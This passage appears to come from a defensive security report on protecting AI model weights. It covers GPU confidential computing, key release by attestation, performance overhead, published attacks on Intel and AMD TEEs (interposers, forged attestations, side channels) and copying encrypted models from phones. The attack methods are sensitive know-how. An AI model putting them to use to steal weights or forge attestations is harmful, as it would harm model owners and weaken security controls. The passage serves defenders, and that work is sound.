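The 1 TB model also needs several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink connections. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, state that Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves this traffic unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it. A confidential virtual machine can have up to eight of these GPUs. Eight Blackwell B200s have about 183 GB of memory each, or 1.46 TB in total, so the model fits. It wouldn't fit on eight Hopper H100s, which have 80 GB each.

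According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the later Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protected area to 72 GPUs in one rack. Traffic between racks still needs separate encryption.

### How the data key reaches the TEE

The owner's key management system (KMS) must not hand the data key to just any server that asks. The exchange works like this:

1. The TEE starts, and the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads. These hashes are called measurements.
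2. The loader contacts the KMS, which replies with a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The loader creates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurements, the challenge and the new public key.
4. The KMS checks the signature, the challenge and the measurements against the owner's policy.
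5. If everything matches, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and sends it back. Only the private key inside the TEE can open it.

The loader then decrypts the package, checks the developer's signature and sends the weights to the GPUs.

The GPUs need checking too. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a random number and receives a signed report containing that number. The signature traces back to a secret that NVIDIA puts in each chip during manufacture. The program compares the report with NVIDIA's list of correct measurements and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been withdrawn. A server on an isolated network needs another way to get this information.

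### What each check prevents

The machine's operator carries all traffic between the TEE and the KMS, so an attacker who has taken over the machine can change or replay any message. The table shows what such an attacker could do if one check were missing.

| Missing check | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's signature | Invent an attestation on an ordinary computer |
| Withdrawn certificates | Use a signing key that is already known to have leaked |
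| The measurements | Run a program in a genuine TEE that copies out the weights |
| The challenge | Reuse an old attestation after getting hold of its private key |
| A signature that covers the public key | Substitute their own public key and receive the data key |
| The GPU's report | Connect an unprotected GPU and read the weights from its memory |

Debug mode can undo the protection even with all these checks in place. Developers use it to look inside a TEE while writing the loader, and an attacker could do the same. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if someone can decrypt the weights in a debug-mode TEE, they can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too.

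NVIDIA's GPUs also have a developer mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that it keeps the encryption on but opens the performance counters, which could reveal something about the computation. The policy should withhold keys from GPUs in either mode, and developers can test the loader with a model that isn't worth stealing.

A retired loader with a known flaw is harder to guard against. If the policy still lists it, an attacker who has kept a copy can run it in a genuine TEE and pass every check, including the fresh challenge. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is another name for a TEE).

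When the company stops using the loader, it should remove the loader's measurements from the policy in the same change, because deleting the loader from its own servers doesn't affect the attacker's copy. Operations staff may want to keep the previous version approved in case the new one fails, which is reasonable for an ordinary update but not when the old version has a known security flaw. The policy also needs to set minimum firmware versions for the processor and GPU, since researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's and AMD's TEEs.

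The wrong people may still be able to get into an approved virtual machine. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. If the key is available to the whole machine, the administrator can take it.

EnclaveX therefore measures the AI program separately and releases the key only to that program. It also prevents the operating system from saving copies of the program's memory. This added no measurable slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine. It seems well worth doing wherever the administrators work for someone other than the model's owner.

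### Are the weights encrypted inside GPU memory?

Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues write that an H100 holds them in readable form and relies on the firewall to keep others out. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, agree about the H100 but say that Blackwell adds memory encryption, which they couldn't test because no cloud provider offered Blackwell's B100 in confidential mode at the time. Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured only speed and assumed the security.

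In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) say that both generations only control access. They cite the study by Gu and colleagues as evidence, but it tested only the H100, so it can't show whether the claim is true of Blackwell.

NVIDIA's description suggests that access control, rather than encryption, protects GPU memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur name encrypted NVLink as a Blackwell improvement but don't list encrypted GPU memory, which would be a strange omission if Blackwell had it. They also write that the GPU decrypts data on arrival in protected memory and then processes it. They mention keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories" in one sentence, but don't explain how this encryption works or which GPUs use it.

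The H100 therefore controls access to its memory but doesn't encrypt it, and the B200 probably does the same. An owner should plan for unencrypted memory on both until NVIDIA plainly states otherwise.

The difference doesn't matter against a cloud administrator who has only software access, because the firewall blocks them either way. It would matter against someone who could read the memory chips directly. These chips sit in the same package as the GPU, and Gu and colleagues consider probing them difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA says confidential mode isn't meant to stop such sophisticated physical attacks.

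### Scrambling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, a way to make stolen memory contents harder to use. AI software normally puts the weights in long, continuous stretches of GPU memory, in a predictable order. Someone who copies the raw memory can use that order to reconstruct the model. CloakLM scatters the weights across memory in random order, in pages of 2 MB, and the serving software stores a map of where they are. The 1 TB model would fill about half a million pages. CloakLM also shuffles the order in which layers load and sends meaningless traffic over PCIe to slow down anyone copying data out.

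In tests on NVIDIA L40S cards with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, researchers could rebuild up to 11 GB of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours without CloakLM. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. The extra traffic raised the time needed to copy out 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

The scrambling did not measurably slow the model's answers. Each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. If the added time stays proportional to model size, the 1 TB model would take an extra 18 minutes to load. An owner using confidential GPUs could probably leave out the extra traffic, because PCIe traffic is already encrypted.

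CloakLM doesn't encrypt anything, and Jain and colleagues describe their aim as making attacks harder, not guaranteeing secrecy. The attack in their test tried different orders of memory segments until the model gave a known correct answer. A cleverer attacker might examine the contents of the pages. For example, if the model is a lightly fine-tuned version of a public one, most of its pages should closely resemble pages of the original, and the attacker could put them in order by comparing the two.

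CloakLM also requires trusting the host's operating system and hypervisor, which a TEE is supposed to make unnecessary. So it can't replace a TEE. It may be useful as an extra obstacle, or on GPUs that have no confidential mode.

### What confidential computing costs

A TEE adds much less overhead than homomorphic encryption, but how much depends heavily on the software. The best recent measurements come from Asad and Grunseid's June 2026 benchmark. They ran the same models with and without confidential computing on one server with eight B200 GPUs, changing nothing else. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low overhead figure, but they also report the bad results in detail.

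| Workload | Loss of speed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, improved software | Under 1% | Almost nothing left to remove |
| Large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% | Encrypted traffic between GPUs |
| Large model on eight GPUs | About 3% | More of the same traffic |
| One GPU, unmodified software | 34% to 39% | GPU waits while each token is copied back |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% | Constant encrypted exchanges between GPUs |

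In confidential mode, the GPU does arithmetic at practically full speed, but sending commands and data in and out takes longer. Each command from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer, and generating one token can take 180 commands or more. In a test with 181 commands per token, confidential mode raised the time per token from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded the commands once and replayed them as a single bundle, the time rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds.

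The 34% to 39% loss arose instead because, in confidential mode, unmodified versions of the serving program SGLang made the GPU wait for each token to be copied back to the processor before starting the next. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the previous one is still being copied. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second. Moving the copying to a separate worker inside the program almost eliminated the loss, but this change was not yet standard in June 2026.

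Encrypting NVLink traffic causes the part of the loss that better software can't fully remove. GPUs that share a model exchange a lot of data while processing the question and much less for each token of the answer, so the loss is largest for short answers. On eight GPUs, it was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, so the second figure could be slightly higher or lower. The 3% in the table is more reliable because it comes from two sessions with five repeats each.

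Training involves heavy exchanges at every step. The 10% to 13% figure applies to training with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic is faster but the exchanges aren't, so the exchanges take up more of each step, and confidential mode made a step 24% longer.

The large model in the table has 229 billion parameters. It ran on four GPUs at 94% of its speed on eight, so its owner could use four and halve the loss. The 1 TB model won't fit on four B200s, which hold only 732 GB. A reasonable first estimate of its loss is about 3% if it mostly writes long answers, but its owner should measure the actual loss.

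NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead in its own Blackwell tests, though it has even more reason to want a low figure. Schambach and colleagues measured much higher overhead on a single H200, from the older Hopper generation. It was 63% with one request at a time and fell to 35% with 64. They used a small model and different software, so the results don't contradict each other, but an owner can't assume that confidential mode will add only 3% overhead. A service that needs 100 ordinary servers would need about three more at a 3% loss and about 54 more at a 35% loss.

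### Loading a terabyte

Confidential mode also slows loading. Asad and Grunseid found that each GPU can receive encrypted data at about 10 GB a second, and that using more processor cores for one GPU doesn't help. But GPUs can load in parallel, so the eight GPUs can load the 1 TB model in about 12.5 seconds, with each receiving 125 GB.

Elsewhere, the same paper gives a speed of only 3.5 GB a second, compared with 51.6 without confidential mode. At those speeds, loading would take 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it's safer to plan for the slower figure.

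Either delay is minor for a service that loads the model once and runs it for weeks. Fetching a terabyte over a 10-gigabit network already takes 13 minutes. Attestation adds time that the benchmark didn't measure. Software that keeps moving weights between processor and GPU memory because the model doesn't fit would be delayed by every transfer, so the owner should use enough GPUs to keep all the weights loaded.

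### An open standard for releasing keys

Each model supplier can build its own key-release system, but a customer who runs models from several suppliers on its own servers then has to accept a different system from each. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for key release. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard is aimed at companies that install valuable models on customers' own infrastructure, where a contract alone can't prevent copying.

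The model's owner signs the conditions for decryption. A key broker, which does the job of the KMS in the steps above, sends a single-use challenge and checks the attestation, including the GPU's where the conditions require it. If anything doesn't match, the broker withholds the key.

The owner can also withdraw access later, which stops the broker from releasing the key again. But a TEE that already has the key can keep running the model unless its program is written to check back and erase it.

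OPAQUE published a specification, a software kit and a suite of 91 tests. All the tests use artificial attestations and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The quick demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process with a placeholder key. Passing the tests therefore shows that the software follows the rules for releasing keys, but not whether a particular server protects the keys.

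OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on a real H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. A company that adopts the standard should test the exchange on its own machines too, including attempts that should fail, such as those with an old loader, debug mode enabled or a repeated challenge.

The standard can't detect an attestation forged with a signing key extracted from a chip, because the signature is valid. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers to the published research on physical attacks. The software is still a developer preview, so it's too early to trust it with a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

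### Who runs models this way

Ordinary customers can use TEEs in the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, although in September 2025 only Google and Microsoft offered H100s in confidential mode for production use, according to Chrapek and colleagues. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* sets out a design for hospitals, banks and other regulated organisations that want to run a supplier's secret model in their own data centres.

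TEEs already have important uses in other fields. Allen and colleagues write that nearly half of the blocks in Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, come from systems that use trusted computing. VentureBeat cites an industry survey in which 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing, but the survey covers every kind of data, so it is weak evidence about the protection of model weights.

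Most AI models still run without this protection, according to Jain and colleagues, who blame a slowdown of roughly 10% to 20%. The 2026 benchmark weakens that argument, at least for companies with Blackwell GPUs and engineers who can adapt the software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper is a design guide and doesn't describe how Anthropic serves Claude. The AI projects it cites as examples are a code sample and an exploratory study.

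A TEE is most useful when the model has to run in someone else's building, because the owner has few other technical ways to keep the operator away from the weights. In the owner's own data centre, a TEE mainly protects against administrators and intruders who have taken over a server. That protection is still valuable for a dangerous model, and RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at its top two security levels. A small company with a less sensitive model would do better to restrict access to its servers and keys first.

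## How the hardware protection has been broken

An owner who sends a data key to a remote server trusts that nobody outside the trusted execution environment (TEE) can read its memory and that only a genuine TEE can sign an attestation. Between September 2025 and May 2026, researchers showed that neither assumption holds reliably on server processors from Intel and AMD. Some of the attacks require physically opening the server, while others require only control of its software.

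### Attacks on the memory connection

A processor with a TEE encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, the removable boards that hold a server's main memory. Two research teams attacked the connection between the processor and a module with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the two.

Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that manipulates the signals between processor and memory and costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The processor then reads or writes at the wrong address, which gives the attacker a way into protected memory. The team's 2024 attack, BadRAM, had achieved something similar by making a memory module report twice its real size, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Battering RAM gets past the start-up checks because the interposer behaves normally until someone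 flips a switch, The Hacker News (2025) reports.

WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, records the traffic without altering it. It targets Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000 when built from second-hand electronics.

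Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, the older type of memory. In October 2025, members of the WireTap team extended their method to DDR5, which newer servers use, in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues). Their set-up again cost less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

| Attack | Hardware affected | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
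| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, including free reading and writing on SGX |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A server's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The key behind an Intel server's attestations, and signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine |

The WireTap attack took 45 minutes to get its key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes and that the attacker must also control the server's kernel. This requirement offers little protection, because the machine's operator already controls the kernel, and a TEE is meant to keep the operator out.

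### The same data always looks the same

All three attacks exploit the way server TEEs encrypt memory. These processors encrypt data using only a key and the memory address, so writing the same data to the same address again produces the same encrypted bytes. AES-GCM avoids this by using a fresh nonce for each encryption.

Suppose an interposer watches one address that holds either 0 or 1:

| Moment | Real content | Encrypted content on the wire |
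|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 7c |
| Second | 1 | e1 |
| Third | 0 | 7c |

An attacker who knows the first two values can read the third without the key. With more known values, the attacker can build a dictionary that translates encrypted blocks back into data, but only if the data have few possible values.

Signing software has this weakness. To sign an attestation, it uses a one-time secret number and works through it a few bits at a time, fetching an entry from a small table for each group of bits. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted entries while the software filled the table, then recognised which ones it fetched. That revealed the secret number, which, together with a single signature, was enough to calculate the private key.

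The weights themselves are a poor target for this method. Each encrypted block is 16 bytes, so in the example model it holds 16 weights. These have 2^128 possible combinations, too many for a dictionary to cover. A thief who wants the full terabyte of weights would do better to try to get a key.

Memory encryption also allows replay if nothing checks that each block is the latest version. An attacker records an encrypted block, waits until the program has changed it, and puts the old version back. The processor then decrypts the old version normally. For example, if the block recorded whether the owner still permits the model to run, the attacker could restore a permission that the owner had withdrawn.

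Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption, but it covered at most 512 MB. The server version had to cover up to 1 TB, and Chuang and colleagues describe its weaker encryption as a trade-off for the larger capacity. With stronger encryption, a nonce and check value of the usual AES-GCM sizes would add 28 bytes to every 64 bytes of memory, though a purpose-built design could use smaller ones. In a dissertation on these TEEs, Wilke criticises the whole trend towards memory encryption without integrity or freshness protection.

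Intel told the TEE.fail team that an update can't change the encryption in existing processors. Some newer Xeon processors offer a mode with integrity checks, which makes redirection attacks such as Battering RAM harder but doesn't help against an attacker who only reads memory traffic.

AMD added a feature called ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. This blocks software attacks, but an interposer can still read the memory traffic directly. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from an AMD Zen 5 processor with this feature.

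### What a thief can do with an attestation key

A page of memory is usually 4 KiB, so if one page of the example model leaks, the thief has 4,096 of its trillion weights, which are useless on their own. A stolen attestation key can let the thief obtain the whole model.

Using an ordinary computer with no TEE, the thief requests the data key from the owner's key management system (KMS). The thief answers the KMS's challenge by using the stolen key to sign an attestation that contains the approved loader's measurements and the thief's own public key. Every check passes, so the KMS encrypts the data key with the thief's public key. A thief who also has the encrypted files can then decrypt the model, and the KMS log shows a normal request.

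The forged attestation can come from a machine the owner has never used. If the KMS policy accepts any up-to-date Intel server, the thief can buy one, extract its key and use it to impersonate a protected server in a distant data centre, and guards at that data centre can't prevent this.

The same attack defeats the check on NVIDIA GPUs. A GPU's signed report proves that a genuine GPU in confidential mode exists somewhere, and the processor's TEE links that GPU to the program that will use it. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's part of the attestation and presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, so they didn't need to extract a key from an NVIDIA chip. They then ran a language-model interface that passed NVIDIA's attestation without any TEE protection.

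Protecting only the attestation key would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that shares one master key among its participants' TEEs. They read a private key directly out of one TEE's memory traffic and used it to obtain the master key. A loader that holds a model's data key could have the same problem if its software produces recognisable patterns when handling the key.

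### Are physical attacks really out of scope?

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations, for the same reason. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against", but whether he or the companies are right depends on where the server is located.

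The vendors' position is reasonable in the owner's own data centre, because the owner decides who enters the building. A bribed technician could still fit an interposer, so a company that plans for insider attacks needs rules about who may open a server.

A large cloud provider also has guards and locked rooms, and an outsider would have trouble finding the right server among thousands. The owner can accept the vendors' position if the likely attacker is another customer or a rogue administrator without physical access. That position is much weaker if the owner wants protection from the provider itself or from a government that can compel it. KU Leuven lists maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes for an attack, and says that an attack would leave no trace. The provider's locks also can't prevent someone from forging attestations elsewhere.

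The exclusion of physical attacks removes most of the protection a model's owner wants on a customer's premises, because the customer has the server, unlimited time and full control of the software. The $1,000 of equipment needed for an attack is negligible compared with the $100 million a model might cost to train. The model's security then depends more on the customer's skills and honesty, the contract and the chance of discovery than on the TEE. A developer might reasonably install a modest model there, but shouldn't install its most dangerous one.

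### Attacks through software alone

Vendors do accept responsibility for attacks through software, and they have had many flaws to fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) surveys many of the attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, most of which assume the attacker controls the hypervisor.

| Attack | What it does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Heracles (2025) | Works out a virtual machine's data from its encrypted memory | Ciphertext hiding on newer processors |
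| RMPocalypse (2025) | Interferes with the table of memory ownership while the processor sets it up | AMD firmware update |
| BadAML (2025) | Slips code into the virtual machine through start-up tables that attestation doesn't measure | Stronger separation inside the virtual machine |
| StackWarp (2026) | Diverts a protected program or corrupts its data | AMD microcode update |
| Fabricked (2026) | Changes the routing of memory traffic during start-up | AMD firmware update |

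StackWarp affects five generations of AMD processors, Zen 1 to Zen 5, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Intel's TDX that Google carried out with Intel's help. The reviewers found one flaw that let a malicious hypervisor take over a protected virtual machine completely, and four that leaked confidential memory of the TDX module, the software that enforces the protection. The module had grown by 34,862 lines of code since version 1.0 to support features such as moving a running virtual machine between servers, and an owner has to trust that code even if they never move a virtual machine.

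Intel has fixed all five flaws in module versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14 and later, depending on the processor. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. The fixes protect a model only if the owner's KMS rejects older versions. Swidowski and colleagues stress that customers who use an outside service for this check must still decide for themselves what to trust.

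An attacker who doesn't own the server must first gain control of it. Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards, such as GPUThor, are one way to do that. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes another Rowhammer attack, GeForge, which took over the host through an RTX 3060. That card has no confidential mode, so GeForge didn't break a TEE.

### When the version number can't be trusted

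Requiring a minimum firmware version works only if an attacker can't lie about the version. AMD tries to prevent such lies with a chain of hashes. Each processor contains a secret seed, and its attestation key depends on how many times the processor has hashed that seed. Firmware at security version 10 receives the seed hashed 245 times, and version 9 receives it hashed 246 times. Version 10 can calculate version 9's value with one more hash, but hashes can't be reversed, so an attacker who breaks version 9 can't produce version 10's key.

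Shen and Qin extracted the seed for the attestation signing keys on Milan, AMD's third-generation EPYC server processor. With the seed, an attacker can calculate the key for every firmware version and sign an attestation that the processor runs the latest firmware. The attack requires control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware, which an operator can do remotely.

Researchers first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the small security processor inside the chip. AMD had blocked that processor from reading the seed for the chip's attestation key after start-up, but not from writing to it. The seed is stored in fuses, which can change from 0 to 1 but never back. One of the researchers' two methods sets a fuse to 1, restarts the machine and checks the attestation key, which changes if the bit was 0 and stays the same if it was already 1.

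AMD replied in April 2026 that no action seemed necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw that was already public. That's a poor answer, because AMD built the chain of hashes so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions, and the old flaw is in the first piece of code in the chip, which can't be changed after manufacture. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so an owner can avoid it by refusing attestations from that generation.

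### Recovering prompts and weights from side channels

A side channel is an unintended way for a computation to leak information, for example through its timing, its power use or the memory addresses it accesses. Encrypting memory hides its contents but not which parts of it a program uses.

The tokenizer is particularly revealing because it looks up each piece of text in a table, so the sequence of addresses reflects the words. The TDXRay attack uses these addresses to recover users' questions from an Intel TDX virtual machine. *OTRO* (2026) explains that the attacker first sends known questions to find where the table entries are in memory. The layout stays fixed until the program restarts, so the attacker can then follow other people's questions. TDXRay reports more than 90% similarity between the reconstructed and original text, across several families of models.

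TDXRay needs no physical access and works while the memory stays encrypted. A defence has to make the tokenizer's memory accesses independent of the text, which *OTRO* explores. Google's review of TDX excluded attacks on memory access patterns, so the fixed module versions are no evidence of safety against them.

Weights are harder to recover from the memory addresses a program reads. To multiply by a block of weights, the program normally reads all of them in the same order, whatever their values, so the addresses reveal little. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack on a step that can leak more, the one that turns each neuron's sum into its output. In SGX, an attacker who controls the operating system can pause the protected program at precise points and record which memory pages it accesses. If those pages depend on the sum, the attacker can choose inputs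 and work back to the weights. The paper also describes an earlier attack that recovered weights from a toy network by changing the settings of the processor's arithmetic unit.

Another attack, HyperTheft, extracted weights in 2024 by watching encrypted memory, according to Unmitigated Risk. *Guess My Weight* (October 2026) instead uses physical measurements of small devices to find the first weight in a network's first layer. The attacker records a device's emissions or similar signals while it multiplies that weight by a known input, then compares them with predictions for different candidate weights. The search starts with rough values and narrows to the exact 32-bit number, without any knowledge of the rest of the model.

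An attacker who recovered one weight per second would need more than 31,000 years to copy a model with a trillion weights. Nobody appears to have copied a model anywhere near that size through a side channel, and an attacker with this much access would probably try to steal the data key instead. Small models on small devices are much more vulnerable.

### Limiting the damage

The most useful change is for the KMS to accept only processors that the owner has registered, instead of every genuine one. Each processor has its own identity, so the owner can register the ones in its servers on delivery. An owner with 20 two-processor servers would list 40 processors. A key stolen from a server that the thief bought is then useless, and the thief has to gain access to one of the 40. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and several blockchain projects have begun to introduce them or to check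 a server's location.

Cloud customers may not know which machines they will get. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes using a second root of trust, a source of proof separate from the processor, to tie an attestation to a known data centre. A thief would then have to defeat both. The model's owner still has to trust whoever runs the data centre, so this protects better against attestations forged outside it than against the provider.

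If a key may have leaked, the owner should remove that processor from the list immediately, without waiting for the manufacturer. After SGX vulnerabilities became public in 2022, affected machines kept their trusted status for months, according to Unmitigated Risk. Intel can restore trust after a software flaw by issuing an update and marking older versions as less secure. Updates are little help against TEE.fail, which worked on a fully updated machine and could work again after the next update. The owner should also search the KMS log for every data key released to that processor's identity and treat the models those keys decrypt as stolen.

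Servers that run the model should stand in locked racks, and two people should be present whenever someone opens a rack. Fitting an interposer normally requires shutting the server down, which also wipes the data key from the TEE's memory, so the loader has to request it again. After an unexplained shutdown, the KMS should withhold the key until someone has inspected the machine. This reduces availability somewhat, but a company with spare servers can leave one off overnight.

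Tamper-detecting hardware can respond to an attack without human action. IBM's 4758, a secure computer for banks from the 1990s, erased its keys if someone opened or drilled into the case or exposed it to extreme temperatures. A server cabinet with similar sensors would make sense on a customer's premises, but it would be larger and harder to maintain, and the customer would have to accept that a false alarm stops the service.

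### What AI chips still lack

Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI chips do not meet their draft SL5 standard. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory protection and code verification depend on a TEE in the CPU, so a compromised CPU puts the GPU at risk too. The draft standard calls for chips that themselves block the host from accessing their memory, whatever software the host runs.

It also requires data to stay encrypted until it is inside the AI chip. The chip would prove its identity with a key installed during manufacture and keep its other keys where the host can't reach them. If an owner released the data key directly to such a chip, a thief with a forged Intel attestation would also have to break the chip to get the weights.

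The second gap is physical protection, because commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The draft standard requires tamper protection, possibly with automatic erasure, for the computing cores and any memory that holds unencrypted data. It also requires shielded racks and separate power conditioning, which should make it harder to pick up radio emissions or learn anything from the power line.

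Current chips have no defence against an attacker who leaks data by combining approved operations. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the chip's firmware checks the order of operations and the owner does not have to trust the main processor, but developers cannot buy it.

Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to press manufacturers for these features while the designs can still change. They list as an open question whether chips that meet the requirements will be available in time.

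## Shipping an encrypted model to phones and other customer devices

A phone is harder to protect than a server because the customer owns it and may be the one trying to steal the model. To run the model, the phone has to store or fetch the decryption key and then decrypt the weights, so at some point everything a thief needs is on the customer's device.

The 1 TB model won't fit on a phone, so suppose the company trains a smaller one with three billion weights (3 GB) and ships it in an app that works offline. Some users will have jailbroken their phones, which means removing the maker's restrictions to get full control of the operating system.

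### Where to keep the key

The company has four main options, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Protection | What it adds | How someone in full control of the phone can still get the model |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file, key in the app | Unpacking the app no longer reveals the model | Find the key in the app's code, or copy the decrypted model from memory |
| Key fetched after login | The company can refuse or cut off an account | Log in normally, then copy the model from memory |
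| Key bound to the phone's secure hardware | The files are useless on another phone | Copy the model from memory on the original phone |
| Model run wholly or partly in a TEE | Some or all of the real weights stay out of ordinary memory | Break the TEE, or work out the weights from the parts outside it |

Storing the key inside the app is a poor choice because one person who finds it can publish it, and others can then use it to decrypt every copy of that version. Fetching the key from a server avoids this. Core ML, Apple's framework for running models on iPhones, has built-in support for this and needs no separate login. The developer encrypts the model with a key stored on Apple's servers, and the phone fetches that key the first time the app loads the model. The phone then stores the key securely, so the model also works offline.

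The third option uses the secure chip or protected area found in most recent phones, which works like a small hardware security module. The company's server encrypts the data key for one phone, and only that phone's secure hardware can decrypt it. But the hardware decrypts the key for the app on request, and the app then decrypts the weights into ordinary memory.

*Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) explains how an attacker with full control of the phone can copy the decrypted model from memory. The attacker uses a free tool such as Frida to intercept the function that loads the model. That function is usually easy to find because most of the software that runs models on phones is open source. So the first three options protect the model in storage and on its way to the phone, but not while it runs.

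### What researchers have recovered from apps

In the best-known measurement of how apps protect their models, now several years old, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020, *Mind Your Weight(s)*) collected 46,753 Android apps from one US and two Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 apps with models on the device, and 602 of these (41%) didn't protect their models at all, so anyone could get the models by unpacking the app.

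They then attacked 82 apps that seemed to encrypt their models, using a deliberately simple tool that copies large blocks of an app's memory just before the app releases them, when the model is fully decrypted. They could get the model to run in only 29 of the apps, partly because many of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, or 62% (the paper prints 66%).

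Many apps buy their models from the same few suppliers, so those 18 models put 347 apps at risk. One app encrypted each of its models and then encrypted the single file that held them, but the tool still found the decrypted models in memory.

Later tools work on more apps. One of them, DeMistify, automatically finds and reuses an app's model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that it succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 apps (83%). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 62%, because the sample wasn't limited to apps with encrypted models.

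Developers now protect their models in more varied ways, but there is little evidence that the protection is much stronger. *THEMIS* (2025) describes a pilot test in which an older memory-copying method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models, and notes that developers often write their own decryption code. But Sun and colleagues' tool had already failed on 38% of the models it detected running, and the pilot covered only a few apps.

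In the newest measurement, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 1,137 model files that Apple itself ships with its operating systems, including copies of the same model for different devices. They found readable weights in 368 and regard that as a lower bound. These are mostly small models for jobs such as filtering text messages, and Apple may not consider them worth encrypting. The researchers didn't test the encryption that Core ML offers to app developers.

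Even a small model can be useful to an attacker. With a copy of the message filter, Agyemang and colleagues could test attacks on it in private. Inserting invisible characters changed the filter's classification of 13 of 20 test messages.

They also tampered with a model on a jailbroken test device. Changing 16 bytes of its weights reversed its prediction on seven of eight test inputs, and they found no check on the weights when the model loaded. The company's app should check the model's signature before loading it. That protects honest customers from tampering by others, although someone who controls the phone can remove the check.

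### Running the whole model in protected memory

Many phones have a TEE called Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor into an ordinary side and a secure side with its own memory. *TZ-LLM* (2025) presents a way to run an entire language model, such as an eight-billion-weight Llama model, on the secure side. The secure side takes extra memory as needed and prepares the next weights while it computes with earlier ones. A small driver lets the secure side use the phone's AI chip.

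*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for on-device AI, reports that this adds 5.2% to 28.3% to the wait for the first token and 1.3% to 4.9% to the time taken to generate the rest. That's a small slowdown, and this would be the best choice for the 3 GB model if the company could use it. But the survey also finds that phones still lack widely adopted software for running models in a TEE without special work by developers. A company that makes its own devices is in a much better position because it controls what runs on the secure side.

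### Hiding only part of the model

Most research assumes that the TEE is too small or too slow for the whole model. The simplest solution is to run a few sensitive layers in the TEE and the rest on the phone's fast processor, as the early system DarkneTZ did. But anyone can copy the layers outside the TEE.

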